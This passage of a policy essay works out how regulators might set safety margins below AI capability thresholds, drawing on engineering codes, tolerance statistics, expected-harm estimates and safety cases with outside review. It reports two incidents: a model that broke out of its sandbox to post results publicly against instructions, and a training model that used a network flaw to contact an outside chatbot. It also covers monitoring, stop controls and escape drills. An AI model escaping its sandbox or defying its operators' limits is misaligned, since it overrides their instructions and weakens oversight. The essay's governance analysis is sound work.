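| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The proposal requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for the true success rate, to be above zero. This is meant to guard against flukes, but a single success is enough to meet the requirement and cross the threshold. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of crossing it in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The number of attempts therefore affects the result as much as the token budget does.

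This threshold also has no margin below it. Opus 4.6 completed no attacks, and Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed more than half. A quarter of a zero success rate is still zero, so a margin would need another scale, such as the number of steps completed. A limit of 16 steps, half the total, would have given a warning at Opus 4.6. But some steps are harder than others. Models tend to get stuck when moving between computers and when getting data out, so half the steps may be much less than half the difficulty.

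A fixed test also goes out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rejects Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, because leading models already solve about 93% of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different problem with a model built to work on its own for long periods. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

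OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused access and built new tests from the failures. The episode concerned the model's inclinations as well as its abilities, but persistence also increases ability. A legal test that allowed ten minutes per task might have been adequate for the earlier models, but it would have missed this behaviour.

### Letting the divisor fall with better testing

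ASME allows a higher stress in a pressure vessel if the maker X-rays the welds. An AI rule could similarly set a divisor of 10 for tests that use a developer's ordinary tools, and 4 for tests that use large token budgets, retraining and outside specialists.

AISI's figures show how this could backfire. With the small budget, the model's measured ability is 40 minutes, and 10 times that is 6 hours 40 minutes, which is under the 8-hour threshold. With the large budget, it is 4 hours, and 4 times that is 16 hours, which is over the threshold. The developer would do better to run the poor test. Thorough testing helps the developer only if it raises the measured ability by a smaller factor than the divisor falls by, which here is 2.5.

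An X-ray can also reveal a defect in a weld, but the welder can repair the seam and X-ray it again. A developer who finds hidden hacking ability in a model has no equally simple repair. The law could require the thorough test for every large model, or require developers to report all their tests and apply the strictest result. Otherwise, the developers seeking the lower divisor would mostly be those who already knew that their models had little hidden ability.

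### A factor calibrated on past models

A calibrated factor would replace the guess of 10 with a calculation. Suppose a regulator has records of how much past models improved between their official test and the best result anyone later got from them. In this invented example, the median model improved threefold, and the gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation (log-scatter) of 0.5. About two thirds of the models improved by a factor of 1.8 to 4.9.

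If the regulator accepts a 1% chance that a model at the limit will later cross the threshold, the required factor is

factor = median gain × e^(2.33 × scatter) = 3 × e^(2.33 × 0.5) = 9.6

The multiplier 2.33 is used because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average. It corresponds to the reliability index in a building code. Dividing 8 hours by 9.6 gives a limit of 50 minutes. If the scatter were 1.0, the factor would be about 31 and the limit about 16 minutes, even though the median model would still have gained only threefold.

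The 1% applies to each model. If developers released 20 models a year exactly at the limit, and the models' later gains were independent, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would cross the threshold.

Load and resistance factor design gives each load its own factor, and an AI rule could likewise give each source of later gains its own factor. Suppose better tools bring a median gain of 1.5 with a scatter of 0.3, and larger token budgets bring a median gain of 2 with a scatter of 0.4. If the two are independent, the median gains multiply to 3 and the scatters combine to √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5. The overall factor is then again 9.6. A developer who already tests with the largest budget anyone could afford would need only the factor for tools, 3.0.

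The regulator should not multiply the separate factors, because that assumes both gains will be extreme for the same model. The factor for tokens alone is 5.1, and 3.0 times 5.1 is about 15, which is too high. Building codes avoid this mistake by combining the strongest wind with a reduced floor load.

### What six models can tell a regulator

The factor of 9.6 is right only if the regulator knows the true median and scatter. Six past models might give the same figures by chance, even if models in general gain more or vary more widely. Statisticians allow for this by replacing 2.33 with a larger value, *k*, from standard tables of one-sided tolerance limits. With six models, *k* is 5.06 if the regulator wants 95% confidence that the factor covers 99% of models. The factor then rises from 9.6 to 3 × e^(5.06 × 0.5), or about 38.

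The next table assumes that the regulator finds a median of 3 and a scatter of 0.5 however many models it measures.

| Past models measured | *k* | Required factor | Longest permitted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.55 | About 590 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 5.06 | 38 | 13 minutes |
| 10 | 3.98 | 22 | 22 minutes |
| 20 | 3.30 | 16 | 31 minutes |
| 100 | 2.68 | 11.5 | 42 minutes |
| Median and scatter known exactly | 2.33 | 9.6 | 50 minutes |

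With six models, not knowing the true median and scatter makes the required margin almost four times as large. If the length of task that models can manage doubled every four months, they would reach the 13-minute limit about eight months before the 50-minute one. Measuring 14 more models would cut the margin by more than half, so developers would have a strong reason to share data on later gains.

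The extra data would help a regulator less if the models shared tools and training methods, as models from one company may. Old models may also be a poor guide to new ones, and the few real measurements already range from no gain to a sixfold gain, depending on the model and the test.

Six models are also too few to show that the gains follow a bell curve. A regulator unwilling to assume any curve could use the largest gain on record as the factor. But it would need records of 299 models to be 95% confident that this factor covered 99% of models in general. With six models, its confidence would be about 6%. A steelmaker can easily break 299 bars in tests, but nobody has 299 comparable frontier models to measure.

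### Starting from expected harm

Calibration can set the distance below a threshold but cannot show that 8 hours is the right threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* approaches that question through expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so AI has added $40 million. If the developer then cuts misuse to a tenth by restricting the model to vetted customers, the added harm falls to $4 million.

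The paper makes this calculation for ten kinds of cyberattack. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It calculates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Its benchmark is $1 billion of damage, the figure California's SB 53 uses in defining catastrophic risk. To reduce the added damage to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

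The SB 53 benchmark is loose because it is for damage from a single incident, while the $68 billion is a year's total, mostly from small crimes. The paper also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes, which companies already use AI to fight. Without those crimes, $18 billion would remain. If the world's cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year, the added harm would still be nearly $14 billion. So the finding that public access exceeds the benchmark holds despite large errors in either figure, provided the estimates of AI's effect are roughly right.

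Those estimates are the weakest part. Anterola and his co-authors chose the figures for AI's effect and for the protection that restricted access gives, and they adjusted the costs of the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. They have not yet calculated how the uncertainty in all these figures affects the total. A regulator would need that result before choosing a margin, just as it needed the scatter in the previous example.

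The paper bases its proposed hacking threshold on the change from no complete attacks on TLO to some, and the threshold would stay the same even if the dollar estimates of harm changed. The harm calculation is therefore more useful for deciding who may use a model than for deciding how capable the model may be.

For biological weapons, the paper lists six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Existing tests mostly measure the knowledge needed for the first stage and part of the third. Preparing and delivering the weapon depend more on practical skill, and there are no generally accepted AI tests for them, so the paper proposes no number. For AI research, it considers whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress, rather than what harm the model could do.

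Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but not as the only basis. A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of that risk. Outsiders can also check a capability score more easily than an estimate of how many crimes a model will cause.

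### Safety cases for AI

A rule based on a required result would leave it to the developer to argue that its system achieves that result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan tie each safety case to a given context, so one model may need separate cases for use by the developer's staff and for public release.

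In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It thinks safety cases for AI training will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned for.

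OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm.

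In a safety case, a developer could cite a low test score and also argue that its safeguards would stop a dangerous model. The second argument would need evidence of how quickly the developer can detect and stop such a model. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

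OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control would have made little difference in September unless somebody had given the order sooner. OpenAI has also set jobs to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An outside reviewer could check both claims by staging an escape and timing the response, much as a boiler inspector can test a safety valve. The drill would not show what happens when monitoring misses an escape.

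### Can an outsider check the argument?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others are that safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of harm. The report acknowledges as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

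A reviewer has to work out how such claims combine. If an argument needs three independent claims to be true, and each is 90% likely, the argument is only 73% likely to hold. If any one of the three would be enough to prevent harm, the argument fails only if all three are false, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Claims about safeguards can combine in this second way, but only if no single flaw would defeat them all.

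In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

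The review shows that outsiders can find weak points in a developer's argument, but it was not an independent check of the evidence. The three reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

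Their agreement is also temporary. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, that conclusion has to be tested again for each stronger model. It depends on measuring capability well, so the elicitation gap is still a problem for this kind of safety case.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold serves as a margin, and even with extensive private data, METR could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it.

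A review can lead to changes in the argument it assesses. When METR (2026) examined an earlier Anthropic report in May, it published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the public report, and explained the differences between them. Without the original, readers could not have told how much the changes had affected METR's verdict.

Outside assessors' access to AI models may improve. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will assess its models and safeguards from a secure site at the company. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI invited these assessors, whereas the French law of 1823 required state engineers to visit boilers even if the owner objected.

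### A default number that evidence can replace

A regulator could combine these approaches by setting a large default factor and accepting a smaller one from any developer with good enough evidence. Similarly, New Zealand's builders could follow the government's standard instructions or use their own design, and toxicologists sometimes replace part of their factor of 100 with measurements.

Suppose the default factor is 38, based on six models, and a new model can manage 40-minute tasks. The model fails because it exceeds the 13-minute limit. If its developer has reliable records of later gains in 100 comparable models, with the same median and scatter, the developer can justify a factor of 11.5. That raises the limit to 42 minutes, and the model passes. Records of 20 models would raise the limit to only 31 minutes, so the model would still fail.

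Developers would ask for an exception only when they expected the evidence to help them. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of unsound cases, a developer who can submit an unsound case to five independent panels has a 23% chance of getting it approved by at least one. The regulator could prevent this by limiting resubmissions and showing each panel the earlier rejections. It should also be able to raise the factor above the default if the evidence turns out worse than was assumed in setting it, as toxicologists can.

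Another combination would follow British nuclear regulation, which Koessler and colleagues report treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, an operator must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI law could similarly approve models with test scores below 13 minutes, require a safety case between 13 minutes and 8 hours, and require stronger safeguards above 8 hours. The model in AISI's tests, at 4 hours, would need a safety case. The 13-minute limit would mainly reduce paperwork for the makers of weaker models, and decisions about the strongest models would depend on reviewers.

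The shared safety standards that OpenAI proposed in late 2026 would also require developers to show, at each threshold, that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal does not specify the threshold level or what would count as passing, so regulators could not yet enforce it.

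Regulators would also have to decide whether to start with numbers or arguments. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves. They argue that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, and that developers are best placed to find better safety methods. Boiler and building law mostly went the other way, starting with numbers and adding performance requirements much later.

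Their approach needs a regulator who can judge what developers submit, so they want governments to build that expertise urgently. New Zealand adopted broad requirements for weatherproof walls before its councils had the staff to check them. A temporary default factor could help while a regulator recruits, because checking a score against a limit takes less expertise than judging a safety case, though it would still need a well-specified test. The law could make the factor expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it. It could also require developers to report later gains in the meantime, so that the next factor would be based on more than six models.
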